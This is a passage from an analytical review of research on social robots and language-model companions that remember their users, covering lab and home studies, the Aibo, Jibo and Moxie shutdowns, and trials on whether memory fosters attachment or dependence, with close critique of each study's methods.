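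People in the memory group began to treat Snackbot more like an acquaintance. They flattered it or gave it a present an average of 0.22 times per visit, compared with 0.03 in the control group. One gave it a battery as a snack. They also volunteered information about themselves more often, 0.68 times per visit compared with 0.25. The children who talked to Hero had shown no such difference, but Lee and colleagues counted unprompted remarks, which probably reveal more about a relationship than the length of an answer to a set question.

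The adults in the memory group were also more cooperative. Near the end of the trial, Snackbot asked people for suggestions for a building tour, invited them to do a neck stretch and offered them a mystery snack in place of the one they had ordered. Lee and colleagues combined the responses into one score, which averaged 0.49 standard deviations above the mean in the memory group and 0.45 below it in the control group (p = 0.02). When Snackbot asked one man in the control group about the tour, he replied, "Snackbot, let's not be ridiculous, can I take my snack?" Lee and colleagues suggest that memory could help a robot persuade people to choose healthy food. Memory would presumably also help a robot sell products.

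Memory also seems to have held people's attention. In the control group, the share who stood upright while talking to Snackbot fell from 66% to 39% as more leaned against the door frame, but posture in the memory group did not change. Both groups rated their satisfaction with the service at just over 6 out of 7, perhaps because the snacks were free. The memory group felt closer to the robot (4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08), but with so few people the difference was not significant (p = 0.1).

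The p-values overstate the certainty of these results. Because people could overhear the robot talking at neighbouring offices, the researchers assigned whole hallways, only ten in all, to one version or the other. Colleagues in a hallway may share a sense of humour or gather round when the robot arrives, but the published analysis treats them as independent. Snackbot also spoke one or two more times per visit in the memory group. All the participants worked in a computer science school, where people may be unusually fond of robots.

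Some remarks caused discomfort. One participant felt awkward when Snackbot remarked that they always ordered Reese's Cups, because it drew attention to how much junk food they ate. Comments about having been out when the robot came by were also sensitive. Yet participants reported no concern about privacy, because they knew that a delivery service keeps a list of orders. They were bothered by hearing an unflattering fact said aloud in an office. The finding is weak evidence of how people would react to a companion that stored what they had told it in confidence.

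### A tutor that pupils liked less

Memory references can also make a robot less likeable. *I Remember You! Interaction with Memory for an Empathic Virtual Robotic Tutor* (Hastie, Lim and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 36 pupils aged 11 and 12. Pairs of pupils spent five minutes on a map exercise at a touch-sensitive table with a robot called Susie. Susie then appeared to move into a tablet, which the pair carried outdoors on a treasure hunt. For half the pupils, the tablet version referred to the earlier exercise, saying things like "Do you remember, we used the compass before on the table". The others heard "You can try using the compass to determine which direction you are heading".

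Pupils with the memory version kept closer to the route, scoring 9.89 out of 11 on average, compared with 9.22 for the others. They also answered more questions correctly, 88.2% compared with 83.3%, but that difference was not significant. Hastie and colleagues conclude that memory improved performance. However, each pair walked one route and got one score, which the analysis counted twice, once for each pupil. Analysing 18 pairs instead of 36 pupils would give a p-value of roughly 0.1. The study also measured how well pupils did on the day, not what they learned.

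Pupils in the memory group liked Susie less than the other group did (3.83 out of 5 compared with 4.33) and found the instructions harder to follow. Part of this gap existed before the treasure hunt, when both groups had met the same robot. The memory group had already rated it slightly lower for likeability (4.11 compared with 4.33) and much lower for being easy to understand (3.94 compared with 4.61). The clearest change was in how soft-hearted Susie seemed, a rating that fell from 4.5 to 3.83 in the memory group over the treasure hunt. The other group's rating fell less, and the change was not significant.

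Hastie and colleagues suggest that Susie came to seem like a hard taskmaster, which is plausible given the script. Hero reminded children that they liked sheep, whereas Susie reminded pupils of a lesson and sometimes of what they had failed to do in it, as in "We didn't try using the compass before on the table". Being asked to think back may also have further burdened pupils who were busy finding their way. It is unclear whether they recognised these lines as signs of memory. When asked whether Susie remembered things about them, pupils with the memory version agreed less than the others did, which the researchers attribute to a misunderstanding of the question.

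### What memory caused

Most of these experiments combined memory with a name, a handshake, shared opinions or extra remarks, which makes the effect of memory hard to isolate. Kasap and Magnenat-Thalmann (2011) addressed this problem by testing four versions of a robot tutor called Eva, covering every combination of memory and personality, so that they could estimate the effect of each separately. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory increased people's engagement with Eva's task and their sense that Eva was socially present.

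Aschenbrenner and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of memory, using a robot head called Kim whose replies come from a language model. They asked 43 people, mostly students, for six facts about themselves, such as their favourite comfort food. A week later each person watched two videos in which Kim answered the same six prompts. In one video Kim suggested ordering pizza, for example, while in the other it suggested the person's own comfort food and added that they had mentioned it. On a seven-point scale, the personal version raised ratings of warmth from 3.07 to 3.91 and of trustworthiness from 3.21 to 4.09. Viewers found Kim fairly disturbing in both versions, but no more so when it had memory. When asked to choose, 27 preferred the version with memory and 16 the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

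Other recent studies suggest that memory has a limited effect. *M2HRI* (2026) found that people rated language-model robots with memory much higher for recall and for awareness of their preferences, but only moderately higher for how natural the conversation felt. In *Designing Personalization Cues for Museum Robots*, visitors rated a guide that forgot their details as less personal than one that remembered them (3.73 compared with 4.57), but not significantly less caring, and they were not significantly less satisfied. *How to express social presence* (Sievers and Russwinkel, 2026) found that memory made no significant difference to whether people felt they were with somebody. It significantly affected only ratings of disturbance, which did not change in Kim's study, so it is still unclear whether memory affects discomfort.

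The experiments suggest that people enjoy it when a robot mentions something harmless about them, and that this makes the robot seem warmer. Memory probably also slows the loss of interest as the novelty wears off over several meetings. With Hero and the mathematics tutor, the groups' feelings about the robot differed after the fourth or fifth session but not after the third. The benefit depends on which fact the robot mentions, as Snackbot's remark about Reese's Cups showed. None of the robots brought up an illness, a bereavement or a quarrel, although people tell companions about such things.

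The evidence on trust is weaker. Viewers called Kim more trustworthy, but they never had to rely on it. Snackbot's requests were closer to a behavioural test, but doing a neck stretch or accepting a cupcake takes little trust.

None of these studies measured attachment in the full sense. Closeness ratings show that a child thinks of a robot as a friend, but not that the child turns to it for comfort or is distressed without it. The mathematics tutor's return after a nine-month absence was an unusual opportunity to study separation, but the relationship questionnaire had no question about whether anyone had missed the robot.

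None of the studies was designed to detect dependence. That would require letting people use a robot as much as they liked, then finding out whether they struggled to cut back or neglected friends and other activities. The researchers decided when the children met the robots, mostly for twenty minutes or less at a time, so no child could choose to spend longer with one. Snackbot's customers decided when to order. Those in the memory group met the robot 5.67 times on average in the second part of the trial, compared with 4.33 times in the control group, but the difference was not significant, and people may order a free snack just because they want one. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of personalised robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) ask when support becomes dependency and note that robot researchers have barely examined such risks. Unlike the robots in these studies,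 a language-model companion with persistent memory is available on a phone at any hour, so it is left to users to limit their time with it.

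## Home robots in use and after shutdown

Owners decide how often to use a robot at home, so home studies can show whether they come to depend on it or lose interest in it. Most of the evidence suggests that they lose interest. Yet some owners grieved when a company stopped supporting their robot, even though these robots remembered little about them.

### Seventy homes over six months

For *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. The robot was Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device about 30 centimetres tall with movable ears and a light in its belly. It responded to voice commands, read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders its owner had set. It also spoke random phrases to make it seem more alive. Karotz kept its owners' settings, but it was not built for open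 conversation, so it had little chance to learn about the owners themselves.

De Graaf and colleagues collected questionnaires and interviews at six points, from two weeks before the robot arrived to six months after. Ratings of the robot dropped at first and later rose. The researchers attribute the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

The rise may also have come from people leaving the study. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) covers 21 participants who agreed to interviews. The researchers interviewed all 21 on the day the robot arrived, 18 after two weeks, 17 after one month, 13 after two months and 7 after six. By the two-month interviews, the people who had rejected the robot had left, and those who remained were more positive about it.

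Suppose five owners rate a robot 2 out of 5 and five others rate it 4, for an average of 3. If the first five leave, the average rises to 4 even though nobody has changed their mind. If the researchers instead followed only the owners who stayed to the end, the rise was a real change of opinion, but only among owners the robot suited.

People of all ages stopped using Karotz for much the same reasons. *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (Jonell, Mendelson and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study of participants aged 8 to 77, in which those who gave up mostly did not enjoy the robot or find it useful. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) adds that the reasons changed with time. A robot had to be enjoyable and easy to use in the first weeks, but to keep people using it for months, it had to do something they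 needed. Karotz faced strong competition from its owners' phones and tablets, which could already give them the weather.

After one month, most participants said in the interviews that the novelty had begun to fade, and after two months it had gone. One woman with young children said she was no longer fully conscious of the robot. A student who still had hers after six months called it a toy that had become boring.

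Some of the seven people who remained had become fond of the robot. Most said they would miss it if someone took it away, and some compared it to a pet. Remarks about emotional attachment rose from 2% of the experiences the researchers coded at two months to 8% at six months. The 8% was only about 15 remarks, all from the third of the group who had stayed. These people also did not expect to lose their robots, because the researchers had promised to let them keep them.

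These owners valued the robot's company more than its usefulness, which is surprising given why others had left. Perhaps the reminders and the radio gave people a reason to keep the robot switched on long enough to grow fond of it. Others disliked the robot's social side and used it as little as possible. In de Graaf's doctoral thesis, *Living with robots*, people at first denied that they could ever have a relationship with a robot, but some acknowledged one after living with it. A survey of people who have never owned a companion may therefore underestimate how many would become attached.

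### A weight-loss coach with eyes

Autom, a robot that helped people diet, held its users' interest for longer. In *Robots at Home* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2008), 45 people who wanted to lose weight recorded what they ate and how much they exercised. A third used Autom, which sat on a counter, looked at the user, spoke and had a touch screen. Another third used a computer with the same screen and software but no eyes or voice. The rest filled in a paper log. The study lasted four weeks, and participants could then continue for two more.

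On average, people used the robot for 50.6 days, the computer for 36.2 and the paper log for 26.7. The robot's average exceeds the study's six weeks because some people kept using it until the researchers collected it, so that average depends partly on the collection dates. The published statistics imply that the comparison included only 33 of the 45 participants. People who drop out of a diet study have often stopped dieting, and leaving them out could change any group's average.

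Kidd and Breazeal measured the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that therapists use to assess whether a patient trusts them and believes they share a goal. On the short version, answers ran from 0 for strong agreement to 600 for strong disagreement. Robot users averaged 68 and computer users 234. The difference is very large, but it comes from only 19 people. On the full questionnaire, robot users also reported a closer alliance than users of the computer or the paper log.

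The Autom study is some of the better evidence on trust in a home robot, because people had to tell Autom what they had eaten every day. But a working alliance is a form of trust rather than attachment.

Autom also used what it remembered to adjust its manner. Each day it asked two of the eight questions from the short inventory, so it got through the full set every four days. From the ninth day on, the software compared the average answer from the latest four days with the average from the four days before:

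change = average of the latest 8 answers − average of the previous 8 answers

If the result was below −25, the software entered a "repair" state, in which the robot talked about how it and the user were getting on. In this formula a high score means a good relationship, although in the published results a low one does. A user whose average fell from 480 to 440, for example, would have a change of −40 and hear the repair dialogue the next time. If the average fell only to 460, the robot would carry on as normal.

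The computer ran the same software as the robot, so it stored the same information and could use the same words. Memory therefore cannot explain why people used the robot for two weeks longer and felt closer to it. The cause must be the eyes, the movement and the voice, though the experiment cannot show which mattered. Amna Carreiro, who named her robot Maya, told ABC7 in *Robot helps dieters shed pounds* that it felt "very caring" compared with logging data on a computer.

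The extra days of use did not lead to greater weight loss. The robot group lost 2.2% of their body weight on average, the computer group 2.0% and the paper group 2.4%. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, since almost everyone who joins a diet study loses some weight at first. They expected the benefits of persistence to appear later, but the study ended too early to test this.

### Losing interest and becoming dependent

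Kidd and Breazeal report that many participants did not want to give Autom back. But most researchers who put robots in homes have struggled to keep people using them. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) summarises earlier work showing that people generally use a home robot less after a few weeks and often stop completely within six months.

Children lose interest too. For *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024), researchers gave 321 children aged eight and nine a small toy robot called Cozmo for eight weeks. Acceptance fell most sharply after two to four weeks. Few children rejected Cozmo from the start. More often, they stopped using it later or used it on and off, mainly because they had other toys and did not feel like playing with it. In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, college students who had a robot kitten at home during a period of isolation also lost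 interest. One said that the kitten had not exactly become boring but had "blended into the rest of my life".

*Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot that led daily half-hour sessions of mental exercises for nine people with dementia. Over a week, they completed 31 of the 63 planned sessions. Two people lost interest and eventually stopped, which accounted for seven of the missed sessions. One participant, who relied on a caregiver's support, completed none. Yet four of the nine asked to keep the robot for longer. Their requests do not show dependence, since the robot offered a treatment they hoped would help them.

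Older people who live alone may keep using a robot for much longer. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) describes five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90, who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot, for 18 months. All five used it in daily life, mostly for greetings, the date, the weather and small talk. At the end, four wanted to continue. The fifth declined because the robot repeated itself.

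Two of the women also looked after the robot. One made it a cushion, and another put a cooling agent beside it after a comment about the heat. This care may be a sign of attachment, but it does not show that they turned to the robot for security. Standard questionnaires showed no consistent improvement in their loneliness or depression. The study shows that some people will keep a robot for 18 months, but it cannot show how common that is because it had only five participants and no comparison group.

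*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on dependence. It studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already used Qrobot, a commercial robot, at home. Families were randomly assigned to keep the robot or have it taken away for eight weeks. Children who kept it became less anxious. Children who lost it improved more in their motivation to be with other people, their understanding of emotions and their empathy towards caregivers and peers.

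This result fits the idea that the robot had been taking the place of people, which is one part of dependence, but Meng and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not record how the children spent their time. The gains may have come from parents playing with their children more once the robot was gone. The study also found that the children whose robot was removed missed out on the reduction in anxiety.

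Home studies give little evidence that robots made many people dependent on them, but few of the studies checked for dependence. Karotz and Cozmo were also unlikely to cause it, since within weeks an owner could see everything they did. The finding may not apply to a companion that can talk about anything.

### Aibo: repairs stop and temples hold funerals

Researchers chose the end date in these studies, but owners of commercial robots have had less warning. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* describes how three of the most promising home robot businesses failed within about a year of each other, around 2019. The older case of Sony's robot dog Aibo shows that a robot can stop working for good without a server shutting down.

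Sony launched Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Aibo could walk, play and respond to its owner, and its behaviour developed from puppy to adult dog, but it could not hold a conversation. Its main functions ran on the robot itself, so each dog kept working after repairs ended until a joint or battery failed, but owners had lost the means of mending the body.

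Former Sony engineers started a business that repaired Aibos with parts from other Aibos. From 2015, the Buddhist temple Kofuku-ji, in Chiba near Tokyo, held funerals for robot dogs whose owners had donated them for parts. A priest chanted over rows of robots tagged with their names and their families' names. By 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 Aibos.

The funerals have become the standard example of grief for a robot. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) cites them as evidence of strong attachment, and Gizmodo mentioned them in its report on Jibo. Public knowledge of them comes mainly from journalists and photographers, who recorded that the ceremonies took place and what some owners said, but nobody measured how distressed the owners were.

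A funeral for a robot dog also doesn't necessarily show grief in Japan, where temples hold memorial services for worn-out dolls and sewing needles. An owner may attend out of gratitude, or because it feels wrong to let strangers take apart something that has been in the family for years. Owners who could not bear to part with their dogs would not have been at the temple, because the funerals were for dogs whose owners had given them up for parts.

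### Jibo: a farewell without a date

Jibo was a white tabletop robot about 30 centimetres tall, with a round screen for a face. Cynthia Breazeal, who had also worked on Autom, founded the company that made it. The company began shipping the robot in September 2017 and soon sold it to the public for $899. Jibo danced, played games and told people the weather. It recognised its owners' faces, turned to greet them when they came in and remembered their birthdays.

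Jibo's maker was already failing by November 2018, when the investment firm SQN Venture Partners bought its assets. In March 2019, Jibo robots told their owners that the servers that let them work would soon be turned off, and that "once that happens, our interactions with each other are going to be limited". Each robot said it hoped its owner would one day tell a more advanced robot that it "said hello", and then it danced.

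The Verge's *They welcomed a robot into their family, now they're mourning its death* reported almost three months later that the servers were still running and that nobody had given owners a shutdown date. When Gizmodo's reporter tried to find out more, the support page had an expired security certificate and emails to the company bounced. According to *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, a WIRED article that Zeus News reproduced, updates had stopped, the servers had begun to malfunction, and management had apparently said nothing to owners for more than six months.

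Owners still had Jibo's body, but the closure threatened the many functions that depended on the servers. Some owners tried to copy the software so they could run it themselves, but by June 2019 they had made little progress. A new company, NTT Disruption, took over in July 2020. *Social robot Jibo does one last dance before its servers shut down*, a forum thread, includes a headline from that month reporting that the company was keeping the robot alive. The takeover came more than a year after the farewell, so many owners had mourned a robot that was still working.

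The Verge interviewed several Jibo owners about the shutdown. Kenneth Williams, who had talked to his Jibo every day during a year without a job, said he "didn't cry or anything" at the news, though it affected him. Joe Nusbaum compared waiting for the shutdown to having somebody very sick at home and not knowing whether the end was close. In Tennessee, Sammy Stuard had to explain servers and financial trouble to his eight-year-old granddaughter, Maddy, who used to chat with Jibo for hours. She wrote to the company that she would save it if she had enough money, and thanked Jibo for being her friend. Her grandfather said she was sad and "a little devastated" but did not break down.

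These accounts suggest real sadness, and in Nusbaum's case the lack of a date seems to have made it worse. But they are a poor guide to how most owners felt, because The Verge found people through a Facebook group with just over 600 members, while customers had ordered about 6,000 robots before Jibo reached the shops. People who had put Jibo in a cupboard would have had little reason to join the group. Taipei Times (2019) reported that one owner, Christal White, had tired of hers. It interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were already talking about moving it to an empty guest bedroom when they heard about the shutdown.

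*Death of a Robot* examined Twitter posts about the end of Jibo, a home robot called Kuri and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity, along with posts about people, animals and objects. Participants read the posts with identifying details removed and judged what each one was about. They usually chose a human, even for posts about robots. Nobody had Opportunity at home, yet its followers could write about it as if a person had died, so mournful public posts are weak evidence that the writer had a bond with the robot.

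### Moxie: a letter for the children

Embodied, a California company, designed Moxie for children aged about 5 to 10. The small blue robot had an animated face and helped children practise social skills and talk about their feelings. Unlike Aibo and Jibo, it later used a large language model for conversation. It cost about $800.

In early December 2024, Embodied told customers that an expected round of investment had fallen through and that it would have to close. It said it could not offer general refunds. Its robot, Moxie, could not talk without the company's servers, and Embodied could not say when it would shut them down, only that it might be within days. Parents therefore had to prepare their children to lose a friend without knowing how long they had.

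Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children, which was more than Jibo's owners received. Parents still had to decide whether to say that the robot was leaving, that it was broken or that the company had run out of money. The explanation matters because a child who had confided in Moxie might otherwise think that something they had said made it leave.

Parents posted videos online of children crying as they heard the news or said goodbye, and press reports spread the videos widely. The children are plainly distressed, but the videos cannot show how many other children took the news calmly, how long the sadness lasted or whether a child was partly reacting to a parent who was upset and filming. A researcher could have followed families before and after the shutdown, but the short notice left almost no time to organise such a study.

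Some of Embodied's former engineers then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets families keep their robots working by running a replacement for the company's server on their own computers. Owners had to install an update on the robot while the old servers were still working. They also needed some technical skill and an account with OpenAI, whose language model produces the replies. Families who missed the update or could not set up the software were left with a silent robot.

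The rescue restored the service, but children did not necessarily get the same companion back. The robot had the same body and face, but different software now generated its words, and a child who had spent months with the original Moxie might well notice the change.

### Mourning a robot that remembers little

The reports on Aibo and Jibo suggest that owners can grieve for a robot that stores almost no information about them. Aibo could not have recalled a conversation, and Jibo's owners described it as remembering little more than their faces and birthdays. Karotz stored settings, and the few people who kept it for six months still expected to miss it.

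Even a small memory may matter a great deal to an owner who sees the robot use it every day. Owners told The Verge that they loved Jibo's personality and attentiveness. When Williams entered the room, Jibo turned and greeted him, which required only a stored face and name. A smart speaker did neither. Some owners bought Jibo a cake on the anniversary of the day they first plugged it in.

The owner's memories may matter more than the robot's. Zhao and McEwen revisited 19 of 20 families who had hosted a reading robot for a few months in 2021, when their children were aged 3 to 6. Four years later the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had the robot. Some used it to play music. Others kept it as a souvenir of when a child was learning to read, much as they might keep a favourite soft toy. Losing such a robot would hurt even if it had stored nothing about the family.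 But these families had chosen to keep theirs, so the study shows affection and nostalgia rather than grief.

Owners had other things to miss as well. Williams lost, or expected to lose, the voice that had greeted him each morning while he was out of work. Stuard said goodbye to the robot when he left in the morning, and his grandchildren liked to ask it questions or see it dance. An owner who loses these may be mourning a period of life or a household habit along with the machine, and journalists' interviews are not enough to tell these losses apart.

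People may grieve more for a robot that remembers more, but none of these studies compared owners who lost similar robots with different memories. The 18-month study in Japan came closest, by accident, when Nagata and colleagues replaced each woman's RoBoHoN with a newer unit that looked and sounded the same. Four of the women noticed no difference. The fifth, who was 85 and had persecutory delusions, was confused because the robot's count of days since its first activation had started over. Her reaction comes close to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that a companion has become someone else after a change to it.

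## Chatbot memory and dependence

Language-model companions can store far more about their users than Jibo or Karotz could, and people can talk to them about anything for as long as they like. Both differences could make dependence more likely, and many users say being remembered matters to them. But when researchers switched memory on for some people and off for others, most of what they measured differed little between the two groups.

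### A past that users share with a companion

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for signs of overreliance on companion chatbots in teenagers' Reddit posts. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and searched them for terms about attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to estimate whether each author was likely to be aged 13 to 17, from clues such as mentions of parents or exams, and to extract passages about themes such as loneliness and difficulty stopping. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics.

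The study cannot show how many teenagers depend on a companion. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so it would have missed many contented users. Nobody verified the posters' ages, and the published quotations were paraphrased to protect their privacy.

Some posts describe dependence, in which users lost control of their chatbot use or gave up other activities for it. One user talked to a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Other users described benefits. One tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt.

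According to Namvarpour and colleagues, a companion seems like a partner because it responds to what the user has just said, appears to have a personality, and shares a past with the user. The shared past gives the user a reason to return to that particular companion. Any chatbot can comfort a teenager after a bad day, but only the one she has talked to for months can connect that day with earlier bad days.

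Many of the posts about memory concern its failures. One user kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Others copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. This work may strengthen the bond, because people are reluctant to abandon something they have put effort into. Some users could therefore find a companion with a poor memory as hard to leave as one with a good memory.

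A shared past also makes it harder to leave an app. If Anna moved to another, she would have to tell it about Biscuit again. Taking her records with her might not be enough, since one Reddit user said a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion.

Namvarpour and colleagues argue that attachment can turn into technical and economic dependence. The operator decides what the companion remembers, which model writes its replies and how much access costs, and an attached user can lose something when any of these changes. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another considered spending money they didn't really have to see how a companion would develop without restrictions. A third compared a model update to an unwanted breakup.

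These posts show that some users feel unable to leave, but not that memory is the reason. People may pay to keep a companion because they like its personality, because talking to it is a daily habit, or because it comforts them late at night.

### Measuring the fear of being forgotten

Chen and colleagues turned similar feelings into a questionnaire. They drew 51 statements from their 52 interviews and dropped two after three experts rated how clear and relevant each one was. They then took the 474 survey participants who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member, and split them at random into two halves. In the first half, they looked for statements that people tended to answer alike, and kept the ones that fell into clear groups. The same grouping fitted the second half's answers acceptably.

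Five interviewees compared the deletion of an AI's memory to a breakup or the loss of an important relationship. One of them had logged in on a new phone, found that the AI no longer remembered them, and felt "a profound sense of grief". The closest statements in the finished scale are that the user would feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognise them after a system update, and that its disappearance would feel like losing an important person. The scale does not use the word "breakup".

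The interviews may overstate how much people worry about this, because the interviewers asked everyone how they would feel if their chat history were erased and the AI no longer remembered them. The published counts are also unreliable. The number of interviewees coded as reacting badly to an AI's unavailability or memory loss is 33 in the text but 13 in the appendix.

Chen and colleagues tested the scale partly by comparing groups. People who saw their AI as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17 out of 5, and people who saw it as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23. This support is weaker than it seems, because someone who has just called an AI a friend will naturally agree that the relationship is unique, so the two measures largely overlap. Scores were only weakly related to the time people spent with the AI each day (a correlation of 0.27) and more closely related to how much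 of the conversation was emotional (0.44), which fits the idea that the scale measures a bond and not just frequent use.

The researchers also removed every statement that counted against a bond, such as "I feel no emotional connection with the AI", because answers to these grouped separately from answers to the rest. Without these statements, a person who tends to agree with everything will score high.

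The scale cannot prove that memory causes attachment, because Chen and colleagues surveyed each person once and did not compare companions with different memories. In responding to the statements about updates and disappearance, participants only predicted how they would feel, as in De Freitas's survey of Replika users. A high score does not measure dependence, since somebody could be heartbroken at losing a companion they talk to for ten minutes a week. The participants were Chinese speakers with an average age of 23, so the results may not apply to other groups.

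### Signs of overreliance and heavy use

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, excluding those that consisted only of role-played stories. Five coders marked each user message for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance. They also looked for 35 kinds of harm, counting a harm only if it was linked to the AI and not to something else in the user's life.

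At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the histories (63.2%), while harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is weak evidence of dependence because the two most frequent behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, are ordinary ways to use a companion. Behaviours closer to dependence were much rarer. In five histories, users suggested that they did not need to talk to other people, and the coders found compulsive returning in only one. However, conversation histories are a poor way to detect these behaviours because they do not show whether the user skipped dinner or stopped seeing friends.

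The behaviours were also concentrated in a few people's histories, with five containing 61% of the messages that the coders marked for overreliance. An average across all users could easily hide a small group with a serious problem.

Nguyen and colleagues found that signs of overreliance often appeared together with harm, but they do not claim that one caused the other. Part of the overlap comes from their definitions. They classed seeking comfort from the AI as a behaviour called "emotional dependence" and also listed "dependency" as a harm, so a single message could easily count as both. Many of the relationships were also short. Of the 63 donors whose records had usable timestamps, at least half had talked to their companion in no more than two sessions.

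In one of the 12 histories with harm, the companion caused it by failing to keep track of the conversation. A man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name. He wrote that he felt it was not listening and that he was completely heartbroken. It gave him practical advice only after he demanded a better answer.

Conversation histories cannot show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, answers part of this question. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

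At first, people who spoke to ChatGPT seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. Across all groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

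The last finding is the best known, but it is a correlation. The researchers assigned each person a voice and topics at random, so the voice or topic probably caused any differences between those groups. But participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. Someone whose partner has just moved out may talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night because they are lonely, and would be lonely without it. The same problem affects the finding that the advantage of voice shrank with heavy use, because the heavy users chose to talk that much.

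Everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been less lonely without it. The researchers did not vary memory, so the trial provides no evidence about whether memory makes people dependent.

### Switching memory on and off

In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's memory as well as its warmth. They randomly assigned 999 people to a model with memory and 997 to a model without it. The model with memory received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. The summaries included the user's preferences and emotions and any advice the AI had given. The other model started every conversation afresh.

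People noticed the difference. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave average ratings of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. But memory changed most other ratings much less than a warm manner did. The table gives the effect of each in points out of 100, comparing memory with no memory and warm models with cold ones:

| Rating | Effect of memory | Effect of warmth |
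|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | None detected | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | None detected | +5.4 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seemed | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some aspects of the relationship but mostly had no effect. They suggest that a warm manner may create an illusion of memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. The children who felt remembered because a mathematics tutor said "nice to see you again" made a similar mistake.

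Another possible reason is that good and bad memory references may have cancelled each other out in an average over thousands of conversations, even if individual references mattered a great deal. Some references pleased the users whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, and others annoyed them. In one role-play, a companion broke off a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's fear of thunder, which it had remembered. In another conversation, a user asked for an iced drink to cool down, and the companion told them not to have anything cold because of a preference it had stored.

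The model's warmth and the topic of conversation had the clearest effects on signs of dependence in the trial. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence, though sadness at the end of a study doesn't show that someone is unable to stop using the AI. They estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

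*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people. Each person talked with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, discussing a different aspect of their relationships each day. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations. A second group's model received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and a third group's model received no information about them.

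Memory did not make people feel closer to the model. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups, or roughly 0.6 points over the five days. The average difference between the groups with and without memory was 0.025 points, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.25. The trial therefore rules out an effect of memory close in size to the effect of talking to the model every day.

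The researchers also tested whether people would rely on the model when they should not. After the last session, the model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those whose model had memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. They did accept more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average (p = 0.03), which might mean they trusted the model more.

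Memory may also have led people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Disclosures also increased faster over the five days in the memory group, yet these participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the effect is real, people may tell a companion with memory more than they realise, and the companion will store it. But this result and the one about plausible suggestions came from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so one or both may be due to chance.

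The effect of memory is hard to isolate, even in a randomised trial. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the model's advice than people in the no-memory group, although the model had no earlier conversation to draw on yet. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise replies were the cause. Both this trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues tested memory together with instructions to use it.

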